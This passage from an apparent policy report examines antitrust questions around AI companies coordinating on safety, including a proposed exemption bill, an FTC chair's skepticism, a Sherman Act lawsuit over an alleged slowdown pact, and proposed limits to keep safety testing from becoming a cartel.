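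A company relying on the exemption would have to prove that it acted in good faith and that no more than an "insubstantial part" of its action served another purpose. The Attorney General could still ask a court to stop the cooperation if it was likely to increase the listed risks overall.

The bill suits a single emergency better than a standing rule in a business. A compute venture exists to make or save money, so its partners would have to show that the testing rule was about safety even though the rest of the contract wasn't. It is also unclear whether one notice at the start would cover every later delay. The section on sharing information and assistance does not protect boycotts, and a rival expelled from the campus might argue that its expulsion was a boycott.

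Just Security's authors support the bill and advised its sponsors. They argue that guidance alone would leave companies open to private and state lawsuits, as it did with cybersecurity until Congress passed an exemption in 2015. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators also tried to put a narrow exemption for AI companies into the annual defence bill.

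The administration has been less welcoming. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson, who had opposed withdrawing the old guidelines, questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. By October the administration was calling the companies' request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

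On 18 September, without waiting for government agencies to act, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow AI development. ABC News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) traces the claim to an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his rivals' approving replies. Amodei had written that the government would need to issue a narrow waiver for some safety conversations, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that his company saw no need to wait for one.

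*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs use both remarks as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead. The plaintiffs don't allege that the safety concerns are fake. The companies may well win, because public agreement with a rival's essay is much weaker evidence of a deal than a signed contract. But a compute venture would have a signed contract, and its partners would have to defend its terms.

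### Safety as cover for a cartel

The suspicion behind these reactions is reasonable. Three developers that owned most of the available chips could set a test that only they could pass, or call a pause whenever prices began to fall. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". One of the Chamber of Commerce's experts, who favoured guidance, pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

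Singh uses a real consortium to show how a safety restriction can favor some firms over their competitors. Anthropic held back its Claude Mythos model because it was so good at finding security flaws, and gave more than 40 companies exclusive access to repair their own systems. Singh accepts that the risks are real, but points out that Google could secure its browser before smaller competitors had the chance, and that large security firms gained the same advantage over small ones. She also notes that OpenAI once called its GPT-2 model too dangerous to release, and the large-scale harm it feared never happened.

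Her remedy is a Justice Department review that limits what members share, how long their exclusive access lasts and what they may use it for. The department issued several review letters quickly during the COVID-19 pandemic, when medical suppliers wanted to cooperate. A compute venture could build similar limits into its founding agreement. Inspectors could tell the other partners only whether a model had passed, without revealing its scores or release date. Any pause could end automatically after 60 days unless an outside panel found that the danger remained. Developers that own no share could rent spare capacity under the same tests and at the same price, which would make it harder for the owners to use the rule to exclude them.
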